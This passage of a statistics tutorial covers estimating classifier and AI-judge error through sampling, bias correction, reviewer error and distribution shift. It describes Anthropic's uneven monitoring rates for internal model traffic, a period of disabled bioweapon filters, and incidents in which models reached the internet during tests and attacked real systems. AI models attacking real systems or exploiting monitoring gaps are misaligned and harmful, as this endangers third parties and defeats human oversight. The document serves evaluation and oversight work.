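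A typical result would be 11 misses near the threshold and none among the others. The reviewer deliberately looked where misses are common, so treating this as an ordinary sample with 11 misses in 1,000 would give an estimate of 10,890 misses in the pile, about ten times too many.

The correction is to weight each miss by the inverse of its probability of selection. A message near the threshold had a 1 in 80 chance of being in the sample (500 out of 40,000), so each miss found there counts as 80. Any other message had a 1 in 1,900 chance, so a miss there counts as 1,900. The estimate is

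11 × 80 + 0 × 1,900 = 880 misses.

This method gives the right answer on average. A miss with selection probability *π* appears in a fraction *π* of samples and adds 1/*π* to the estimate each time, so it adds one on average.

The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is about 995 misses for an even sample of 1,000 and about 510 for the stratified sample. An even sample would need about 3,800 checks to match that. Nearly all of the gain comes from reading more messages near the threshold. Dividing the 1,000 checks in proportion to the sizes of the groups, with 40 near the threshold and 960 elsewhere, would lower the standard error only to about 985.

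The best division gives each group checks in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here that means about 380 checks near the threshold and 620 elsewhere, for a standard error of 496, so the even split was already close to the best. A reviewer has to guess the standard deviations in advance, but a rough guess is enough here.

However, the standard error can make the estimate look more reliable than it is. About 95% of the time, the 500 checks away from the threshold find no miss, so the estimate comes only from the messages near the threshold and averages 900. In the other 5% or so, each miss found adds 1,900 to the estimate. A reviewer who finds no miss in the larger group can't tell whether it contains 100 misses or several thousand. The zero-failure bound for 500 clean checks allows about 5,700 misses among the 950,000, which alone would lower recall to 61%.

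For comparison, if there are no misses among 1,000 checks spread evenly over the whole unflagged pile, the upper bound on misses is only 2,960. The stratified sample is better for estimating the number of misses but worse for ruling out a large number. Somebody who wants to vouch for the classifier usually needs to rule out a large number, so they should put most of the checks where they expect to find no misses.

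The gain also depends on misses being concentrated near the threshold. A classifier can score harmful messages far below the threshold, for example when messages of that kind were absent from its training data.

Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected. If the reviewer had read only messages near the threshold, the estimate would have left out the other 100 misses, whatever the weights. Checking only flagged items is an extreme case, because no unflagged message can be selected.

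Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, samples its staff's use of them at very uneven rates, which it describes in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, lists the rates. One automated monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that models take through common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02% of all other traffic. Staff then read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. If the 0.2% sample is random, one problem found in it represents about 500 in the traffic it came from.

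Some non-coding use is not monitored at all. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to such exemptions and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. That would also make it possible to weight the results.

Active testing is a form of uneven sampling in which each item has its own selection probability, usually based on a second model's estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The tester revises these estimates as hand checks come in. The weights are again the inverses of the selection probabilities. If the estimates are good, the reviewer reads mostly items the classifier is more likely to get wrong, and needs fewer checks for the same standard error.

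If the models' scores are inaccurate, the estimate becomes erratic. Suppose both models score a harmful message as obviously harmless, and it gets a selection probability of 1 in 20,000. If the reviewer draws it, it adds 20,000 misses to the estimate. A simple safeguard is to choose part of the sample uniformly at random. If 500 of the 1,000 checks come at random from the whole unflagged pile, every message has at least a 1 in 1,980 chance of selection, so no single miss can add more than 1,980 to the estimate.

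### Correcting an automated judge

A language model can label every message cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. If its mistakes go mostly in one direction, the average of its labels is biased, no matter how many messages it reads. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of hand checks to measure that bias and subtract it.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for a yes-or-no label:

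*θ̂* = *p̂* − (1/*m*) × Σ(*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ).

Here *p̂* is the share of items that the automated judge calls harmful. The sum runs over *m* randomly chosen items that a person has also checked. *Ŷ*ⱼ is the judge's label for item *j* and *Y*ⱼ is the person's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second part of the formula is therefore the judge's average error on the hand-checked items.

Suppose a judge reads all 10,000 flagged messages in the running example and calls 8,700 of them harmful, which would make precision 87%. A person checks a random 500 of the 10,000 and calls 450 harmful. The judge calls 20 of those 450 harmless and five of the other 50 harmful. The judge's average error is therefore (5 − 20)/500, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 87% + 3% = 90%.

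The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 points for the 500 hand checks alone. Without the judge, a reviewer would need about 920 hand checks to get the same standard error.

The same paper's formula for the variance explains when this helps. In simplified notation it is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − (*p* − *θ*)²)/*m*,

where *n* is the number of items that only the judge labels, *p* is the share it would call harmful, *θ* is the true share, and *d* is how often the judge and the person disagree. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more items, and disappears if it labels the whole pile. The second term depends on the number of hand checks, so beyond some point more automated labels hardly help. With hand checks alone, the variance is *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*m*. Once the judge has labelled everything, its labels reduce the variance if *d* − (*p* − *θ*)² is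 smaller than *θ*(1 − *θ*). Among the flagged messages, the two figures are about 0.05 and 0.09.

For rare misses the condition is much harder to meet. Only about 0.1% of the unflagged messages are harmful, so the judge has to disagree with the person on fewer than about one message in 1,000. Take three judges that each find 900 of the 1,000 misses but differ in how many harmless messages they wrongly call harmful. With 1,000 hand checks, the standard error of the estimated number of misses would be:

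| Harmless messages the judge wrongly calls harmful | Basic formula | With a tuned weight on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 445 | 434 |
| 1,100 | 1,090 | 768 |
| 9,890 | 3,130 | 957 |

Without any judge, the figure is 995. Although the judge in the bottom row labels 99% of harmless messages correctly, using it with the basic formula makes the estimate three times as uncertain as hand checks alone. The last column uses PPI++, a 2024 refinement that multiplies the judge's labels by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. For a poor judge, the factor is close to zero, so the result is about as good as hand checks alone. The figures in that column use the best possible factor, which a reviewer would have to estimate from the data.

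The best of the three judges disagrees with the person so rarely that 82% of samples of 1,000 contain no disagreements. The measured bias and its estimated standard error are then both zero, just as the textbook normal interval has zero width for a sample with no failures. But the zero-failure bound still allows for up to about 2,960 disagreements in the pile.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a related method, which estimates how often the judge is right on each kind of item and then solves for the true share. In the example above, the judge is right on 95.6% of harmful messages and 90% of harmless ones, which again corrects the estimate from 87% to 90%. The paper reports that a sufficiently accurate judge can give an estimate with lower variance than human checks alone, and that dividing the hand checks well between the types of answer narrows the interval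 further.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search rankings. People judge one document at a time, but the score is for a whole query, such as the share of the top ten results that are relevant, and the standard formula can't handle that mismatch. The researchers reformulated the problem so that the formula works, and tested their version on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems. Like the others, they accept that the LLM judge is biased and use their human labels to measure the bias.

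### Anthropic's review of its contractor chats

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details from the company's risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught.

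To look for misuse afterwards, Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen what the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff then read some of them:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
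| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to get harmful output from it. The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends.

That conclusion needs no statistics for the 62 transcripts, because staff read every one. The red-teaming sample is weaker evidence, since with 30 clean checks out of 378, as many as 34 of the transcripts could still be real misuse at 95% confidence. This group deserves particular attention because Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors before April 2026, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Reading the other 348 would have shown whether any of the flagged transcripts were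 real misuse, as far as a reader can tell a tester from an impostor.

Neither The Next Web nor the security blog's commentary mentions anyone reading a sample of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. If nobody did, the hand check measured the screen's precision but did not estimate what the screen missed. The Next Web writes that Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period, but the commentary refers to "retained transcripts". The screen could not select any conversation that Anthropic had not kept.

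An elusion sample of a practical size could have exposed a screen that was failing on a large scale, but it couldn't have ruled out misuse by one determined person. If a thousand exchanges were drawn at random from the 133 million and all were harmless, there could still be up to about 400,000 harmful ones. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about four million clean checks.

Anthropic could also have tested the screen on the red-teaming transcripts. Many of them presumably contained requests that the screen should have flagged, and Anthropic could have counted how many of those it did flag. Neither account gives that figure. It would estimate recall on requests written by testers, and people who wanted to avoid attention might write differently.

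Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, based on both the reading and its view that serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks. Most of the conversations were short, and if that view is right, a few missed exchanges matter much less. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that somebody stuck on one particular step could get substantial help from a single conversation.

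In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, 2026). The company came across them only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out.

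The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a small test of its recall. Anthropic knew about these four only because they had turned up in earlier searches or by luck, and incidents that are easy to find once are probably easier to find again. Even if the four had been a random sample of all such incidents, finding every one would show only, with 95% confidence, that the search catches at least 47% of them.

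## When the human reviewer is wrong

The bounds so far assume that the reviewer judges every label correctly. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a hand check is a measurement with errors of its own. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer marks a right label wrong, and *b* the chance that they pass a wrong one. If the classifier's error rate is *p*, the share of labels that the reviewer marks wrong is on average

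*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Here *p*(1 − *b*) is the real errors that the reviewer catches, and (1 − *p*)*a* is the right labels that they mark by mistake. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%, a reviewer who read all million messages in the running example would get these results:

| | Marked wrong | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Right labels | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
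| Total | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewer marks about 1.16% of the labels as wrong, nearly six times the true error rate, and 86% of those marks are mistakes. Even a small *a* produces many mistaken marks, because there are 499 right labels for every wrong one.

### Correcting the count

Solving the equation for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction gives (1.158% − 1%)/0.79, or 0.2%, in the example.

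The correction works much less well on a sample. The reviewer marks about 12 labels in 1,000 on average, but 28% of samples contain nine marks or fewer, and the correction then gives a negative error rate. The corrected rate has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points, twice the error rate it is meant to estimate. The reviewer also has to know *a* very precisely. If its true value is 1%, the corrected rate averages 0.33% when the reviewer believes *a* is 0.9%, and 0.07% when they believe it is 1.1%. Measuring *a* to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labels already known to be right.

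Rechecking only the dozen labels marked wrong takes much less work. About ten will turn out to be right, and if the second check is accurate, *a* is effectively zero. Nobody has rechecked the other 988, so *b* is still 20%.

When *a* is zero, *q* is *p*(1 − *b*). A clean sample of 1,000 limits *q* to 0.299%. If *b* is 20%, this limits *p* to 0.299%/0.8, or about 0.37% instead of 0.30%. If *b* were 50%, the limit on *p* would be 0.60%. A reviewer who passes everything unread has a *b* of 100%, so all their samples are clean and put no limit on *p*.

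One way to measure *b* is to plant labels known to be wrong among the ones the reviewer checks. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the estimate of *b* is 20%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 34%. If *b* were 34%, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample would be 0.45%. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the classifier's real ones, or the estimate of *b* will be too low.

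### Slips and double labelling

Some reviewer errors are slips, which the reviewer would have avoided by paying more attention. Slips may be more common when there is little to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Reading messages is a different task, but a reviewer in the running example sees only one wrong label in 500. If errors planted to test the reviewer are much more common than that, the reviewer may be more alert during the test than in ordinary work.

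In double labelling, two people judge each message separately and a third settles any disagreement. Suppose all three have the same *a* and *b* as before and make their mistakes independently. The chance of marking a right label wrong falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of passing a wrong one falls from 20% to 10.4%. The third person reads only about 20 messages in every 1,000. The share of labels marked wrong is then 0.21%, close to the true 0.2%, partly because the remaining mistakes in the two directions nearly cancel.

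The improvement depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If neither of the first two reviewers knows a slang word for a drug, they will both pass the same wrong labels, and the third will never see them.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers who use several labellers usually report how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. In the running example, someone who calls every message harmless agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

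*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each person used the labels at the same rates but without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the person who calls everything harmless, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 99%, so kappa is 0. The classifier agrees with a perfect reviewer on 99.8% of messages, compared with 98.02% by chance, so its kappa is 0.90.

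With more categories, chance agreement is usually lower. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), one of the researchers sorted 100 conversations into 12 health-topic categories and agreed with a language model's labels 82% of the time. Chance agreement was 17%, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or 0.78. By a widely used convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are called "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". A variant called Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two labellers.

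In *When Less Is More* (2026), three annotators sorted 1,000 workplace queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related and personal, and a senior annotator broke ties. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 among the annotators, and Cohen's kappa was 0.82 between the classifier and their majority label. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

High agreement between reviewers does not show that their labels are right. If the guidelines leave out one kind of harmful message, two reviewers who follow them can both pass every message of that kind and still agree on the whole sample, with a kappa of 1.

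### Categories where no fact settles the label

Rereading can correct a reviewer's slip, but some disagreements come from the category itself. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors labelled 300 chatbot conversations by whether the user's task had been completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, for a kappa of only 0.25. They concluded that the model they were checking mostly responded to whether the user had set a concrete task at all. A conversation that consists only of "Hi" has no task to complete, so rereading it won't settle which label is right.

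In cases like this, *a* and *b* have no definite values, because there is no right label to compare the reviewer's label with. The classifier's error rate depends on whose labels are treated as correct. One author agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. The sample contained equal numbers of each model label. When the authors reweighted it to match the full dataset, the figures became 72% and 81%, so the second author now agreed with the model more than the first.

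A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. If reasonable reviewers would disagree about 3,000 of the messages counted as correctly labelled in the running example, the classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.5%, even after someone had read all one million messages.

Ambiguity does not always account for a classifier's disagreement with human reviewers, though. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 messages to a chatbot as collaborative or directive. The category was hard for people too, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.51, but the classifier's kappa with their majority label was considerably lower, at 0.27.

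*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) makes a more favourable argument for its classifier. Kappa was 0.61 among two human reviewers and the model, but 0.74 between the model and the human consensus. The researchers take this as a sign that the disagreements came from ambiguity rather than systematic error. However, a consensus is usually more reliable than one person's label, so careless mistakes by individual reviewers would produce the same pattern. A mistake shared by the reviewers and the model would raise both figures.

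Another option is to drop the categories that people and the model can't label consistently. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) dropped every category with a kappa of 0.60 or less. One of these was whether a chatbot had accepted a user's wish to talk only to it, which had a kappa of 0.28.

### Seeing the classifier's answer first

A reviewer who sees the classifier's label before deciding may be drawn towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so about 20% of the time. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and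 46%.

An ordinary hand check puts the reviewer in much the same position, which raises *b*. The usual remedy is blind labelling, in which the reviewer labels the input without seeing the classifier's answer and someone compares the two afterwards. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* both did this. If every message in the sample was flagged, the reviewer already knows the classifier's answer, so blinding also requires mixing in some unflagged messages.

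When the reviewer labels blind, every slip they make looks like an error by the classifier. Someone has to look again at the disagreements, and anchoring can return at that stage. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which reports kappas of 0.75 to 0.91 for labels from GPT-4o, used the model's written reasoning to help settle disagreements with human labels. The reasoning may reveal something the person overlooked, but it may also persuade them of a wrong answer. It is safer to show the person settling the disagreement both labels without saying which is the model's.

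### OpenAI's check of its ChatGPT-use classifiers

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages to ChatGPT. To protect privacy, nobody on the team read the messages. The researchers instead checked the classifiers against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another chatbot, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to ChatGPT. They acknowledge that many of their categories depend on what the user intended, which they never observe, so they treat the labels as the best guesses a person would make.

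Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, reports that the validation sample was 149 conversations. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for interaction quality, which is whether the user seemed satisfied with the reply. A kappa of 0.13 means the annotators agreed barely more than they would by chance, so their interaction-quality labels are a poor standard for judging the classifier.

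If a classifier agreed with people on about 80% of 149 conversations, the margin of error would be about six points either way. Even if they agreed on all 149, the upper limit on the rate of disagreement would be 2%. This precision is good enough for broad findings, such as the estimate that 49% of messages ask for information or advice and 40% ask ChatGPT to produce something.

A check of 149 conversations is too small for rare categories. Chatterji and colleagues report that only 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, whereas earlier work ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use. At 1.9%, 149 conversations would contain about three examples. A classifier that missed half of such messages would halve the reported share, and a check of this size would probably not reveal the error.

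The remaining 11% of messages are "expressing", in which the user neither asks for information nor requests a task. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tested a classifier for these three categories on about 50 conversations from each of four countries. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader called expressing, but the human agreed with only 35% of its expressing labels. It therefore reported the category about 2.2 times as often as the human did. The researchers describe overall agreement as substantial, so a classifier can have a good kappa and still do badly on one category.

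Thoughtful Technologist also suggests that one of the main findings, the rise in non-work messages from 53% to 73% in a year, might reflect classification bias. Constant error rates could not have produced this rise, because by the equation for *q*, the difference between two measured shares is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* were both 10%, a measured rise of 20 points would mean a true rise of 25. The classifier's error rates would have had to change during the year to create a false trend, perhaps because people began to phrase work requests differently. A sample of 149 is too small to test for such a change month by month.

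OpenAI has since used the same prompts for Signals, a public dataset based on 100,000 messages a month. With a sample that large, the sampling error in an overall share is at most about 0.3 percentage points, so the classifiers' mistakes probably cause more error.

### The MIT incident tracker's ten reports

The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports of harm involving AI. For a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately classified ten reports under five schemes, including the severity of the harm and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their disagreements to reach consensus labels, and the team compared eight models' labels with these. The team chose one report from each of seven risk areas and an extra one from each of the three most common, so the sample was not random.

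For ratings on an ordered scale, the team used a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. Before their discussion, the two reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Four of the eight models scored below zero on the EU risk level, which is worse than chance.

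The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on every scheme.

Ten reports are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. By the zero-failure bound, a model that matched the consensus on all ten might still match it on only 74% of similar reports. For a model that matched on eight of ten, the exact 95% interval for the match rate is 44% to 97%. The MIT team treats differences of one or two reports as noise.

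The team also tested the new instructions on the same ten reports that had prompted them. It tried six versions, one for each clarification and one with all five. If every version would match the consensus on 70% of reports in the long run, and their results were independent, there would still be a 62% chance that at least one matched it on nine or ten of these reports. In practice the results would be related, which would lower that figure, but the best of several scores is still likely to be higher than that version's long-run rate. The team plans to set aside other human-reviewed reports to check the revised tracker.

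Anthropic took a similar risk in a study of about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. It revised its definitions and prompts until people and the model agreed more than 80% of the time on WildChat conversations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* instead refined its classifier on one set of conversations and tested it on another. Agreement with the human consensus was nearly the same on both, which is good evidence that the researchers had not merely fitted the prompt to the first set.

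The human baseline in the MIT pilot is also easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree only 82% of the time. If their consensus is always right, a model that is right 82% of the time reaches the baseline while making nearly twice as many mistakes as either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model and each reviewer with labels from other people.

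A sample of ten can still expose a serious problem. The negative scores on the EU risk level were a good reason to look at the instructions, and the team can now use the pilot to design a larger study.

### Errors in standard test sets

Developers often measure a classifier against a published test set instead of checking its outputs themselves. The labels in those sets usually come from people, and they contain mistakes too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used sets. They used trained models to find items whose labels looked wrong, then paid people to recheck them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are minimums because nobody rechecked the items the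 models had not picked out.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of language models' knowledge, contain an error. The estimate is based on 5,700 questions that people re-examined. In the virology section, 57% of the re-examined questions contained an error.

A test set with 3.3% wrong labels is like a reviewer with an *a* of 3.3%. A perfect classifier would appear to have an error rate of 3.3%, and the classifier in the running example would appear to have a rate of about 3.5%. A classifier that learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score better than either.

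### When a language model does the reviewing

A language model can act as the judge in place of the human reviewer, and the same equations apply with the judge's *a* and *b*. However, *b* depends on whether the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose each recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful messages. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will catch about 900 of the classifier's 1,000 misses. If both fail on the same messages, the judge will catch none of them, and every sample of unflagged messages will look free of misses. A general test of recall can't distinguish these cases, because the judge scores 90% in both.

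Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Choosing a judge from another developer may therefore help less than people expect.

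A judge can agree with other models, and with itself on repeated runs, and still be wrong. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* used both checks but also compared the judge with a human coder on 111 replies. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, but some of those classifications could be repeated mistakes.

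To find out whether the judge shares the classifier's mistakes, people have to check outputs that both models labelled the same way. Prediction-powered inference includes these outputs when people hand-check a random sample of everything the judge labelled. But in the running example, 1,000 random unflagged messages contain only about one miss on average, so checking them would barely test whether the judge can catch misses.

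## When the checked sample does not represent the inputs in question

Even if the reviewer makes no mistakes, a bound for one month's messages may not hold for the next. Suppose 1,000 random checks of last month's messages turn up no errors, which limits last month's error rate to 0.30%. If 5% of next month's messages are of a kind nobody sent last month, the classifier could get all of those wrong, so the limit for next month is about 5.3%. More checks of last month's messages can't bring that limit below 5%.

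Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that occur with the same probabilities as in actual use. They say that only this kind of testing directly supports an estimate of reliability.

### Samples from a convenient source

A public dataset is usually easier to get than a random sample of real traffic. OpenAI's researchers, for example, checked their ChatGPT classifiers on conversations with a different chatbot. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the source of the test data matters in hate speech detection. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day on Twitter, had three people label each one, and ran publicly available detection models on them. The models' average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, was 9.4%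 on the random tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets.

Part of this gap is probably due to how rare hateful tweets were in the random sample, at only 0.7%. Precision falls as harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless items stay the same. In the running example, 1% of messages are harmful and precision is 90%. With the same error rates, precision would be 99.9% if half the messages were harmful and 47% if only 0.1% were.

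The kind of hate also differed. In two-thirds of the languages and countries, political hate was much more common in the random tweets than in the academic datasets. The models did better where the targets of hate in the datasets matched those in the random tweets, but the amount of labelled data made no clear difference.

Even a test on many datasets can overstate how well a classifier will do on new ones if its training items came from the same datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. On held-out items from those datasets, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of misranking such a pair rose from 0.4% to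 8.8%.

Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could score well just by recognising where a prompt came from. A program that Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. This does not fully explain the gap, which was also large on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

A classifier may handle some unfamiliar topics well but not others. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a test of a classifier on four risk topics left out of its training. On three of them it did about as well as with full training, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. A developer who had checked only the other three would not have discovered this drop.

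The length of the input can matter as much as its topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One classifier, trained on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside very long prompts full of code. Because it flagged almost none of the harmless long prompts, and few long prompts are attacks, it would have looked nearly perfect in a random check of long prompts. Training on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to do the same job, missed 9% of the short attacks and 6% of the long ones.

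*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an even larger failure, in language models that judge whether another model's reply is harmful. Earlier studies had found that such judges agreed closely with people. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under several methods of attack, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had called harmful. That judge had therefore got every harmless reply in the set wrong, so these cases were unusually hard and the result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on all replies.

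### The remade ImageNet test set

A new test set can differ from the original even when its makers try to copy it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across the models tested. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

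Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. Sampling error could account for only about one point. There was also little sign that the scores had been inflated by the years researchers spent tuning their models on the original test set. If they had been, the newest models, which had been through the most tuning, should have lost the most, but the better models lost slightly less and the ranking hardly changed.

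The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original set. Small choices about which images to include had lowered the models' scores by about five years' worth of progress.

### Changes after the check

Language changes over time, and a classifier's error rate can change with it. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score on hateful posts, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

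Most of that fall seems to come from a change in the mix of posts. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged almost nothing in either year, so its scores give a good estimate of the share of posts that were hateful, which was about half in 2017 and about 30% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, but that its false alarms rose from about 30% to 36% of the other posts. Its performance did decline, but by much less than the F1 scores suggest.

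Di Bonaventura and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence that new words cause errors. They used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one of which contained a recently coined word. If a model gave the two sentences different labels, at least one label had to be wrong. GPT-4o gave different labels in 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%.

People also change what they write in response to the classifier. Suppose it catches 9,000 of 10,000 harmful messages one month, and the next month the senders of 3,000 of those 9,000 reword them and get them through. Misses rise from 1,000 to 4,000, and recall falls from 90% to 60%, although the classifier hasn't changed. The senders don't need to know how it works, only which of their messages arrived. Other people may learn to avoid harmless words that got their messages blocked, which would reduce false alarms.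 A sample taken before the classifier went into use contains none of these reworded messages.

### Groups too small to show up

A random sample from the right source can still reveal little about a small group. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are in one language, and the classifier makes all 2,000 of its errors on those messages. The error rate is then 20% in that language, zero in the others, and 0.2% overall.

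A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten messages in that language and has a 13.5% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, the reviewer would correctly report that the overall error rate is at most 0.30%. That limit allows about 3,000 errors in a million messages. All of them could be among the roughly 10,000 messages in the minority language, for an error rate of 30% in that language.

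The reviewer can solve this by sampling the group separately. Checking 14 random inputs in the minority language would have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. To rule out an error rate above 1% in one group with 95% confidence, the reviewer needs about 300 checks with no errors. With 20 groups, however, each 1% limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence that all 20 hold, the reviewer needs about 600 error-free checks per group, or 12,000 in total.

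Rare harms make this harder. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 random tweets from Kenya and found only 31 hateful ones. The best models' average precision was 9.1% on the Kenyan tweets and 42.9% on Indian tweets, but the Kenyan figure is very uncertain because it rests on so few hateful examples. Hate was also several times more common in the Indian tweets, which by itself tends to raise average precision.

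The reviewer also has to think of the right groups to check. If nobody checks the minority language and its share of traffic grows from 1% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from 0.2% to 2%.

### When rare test inputs become common in use

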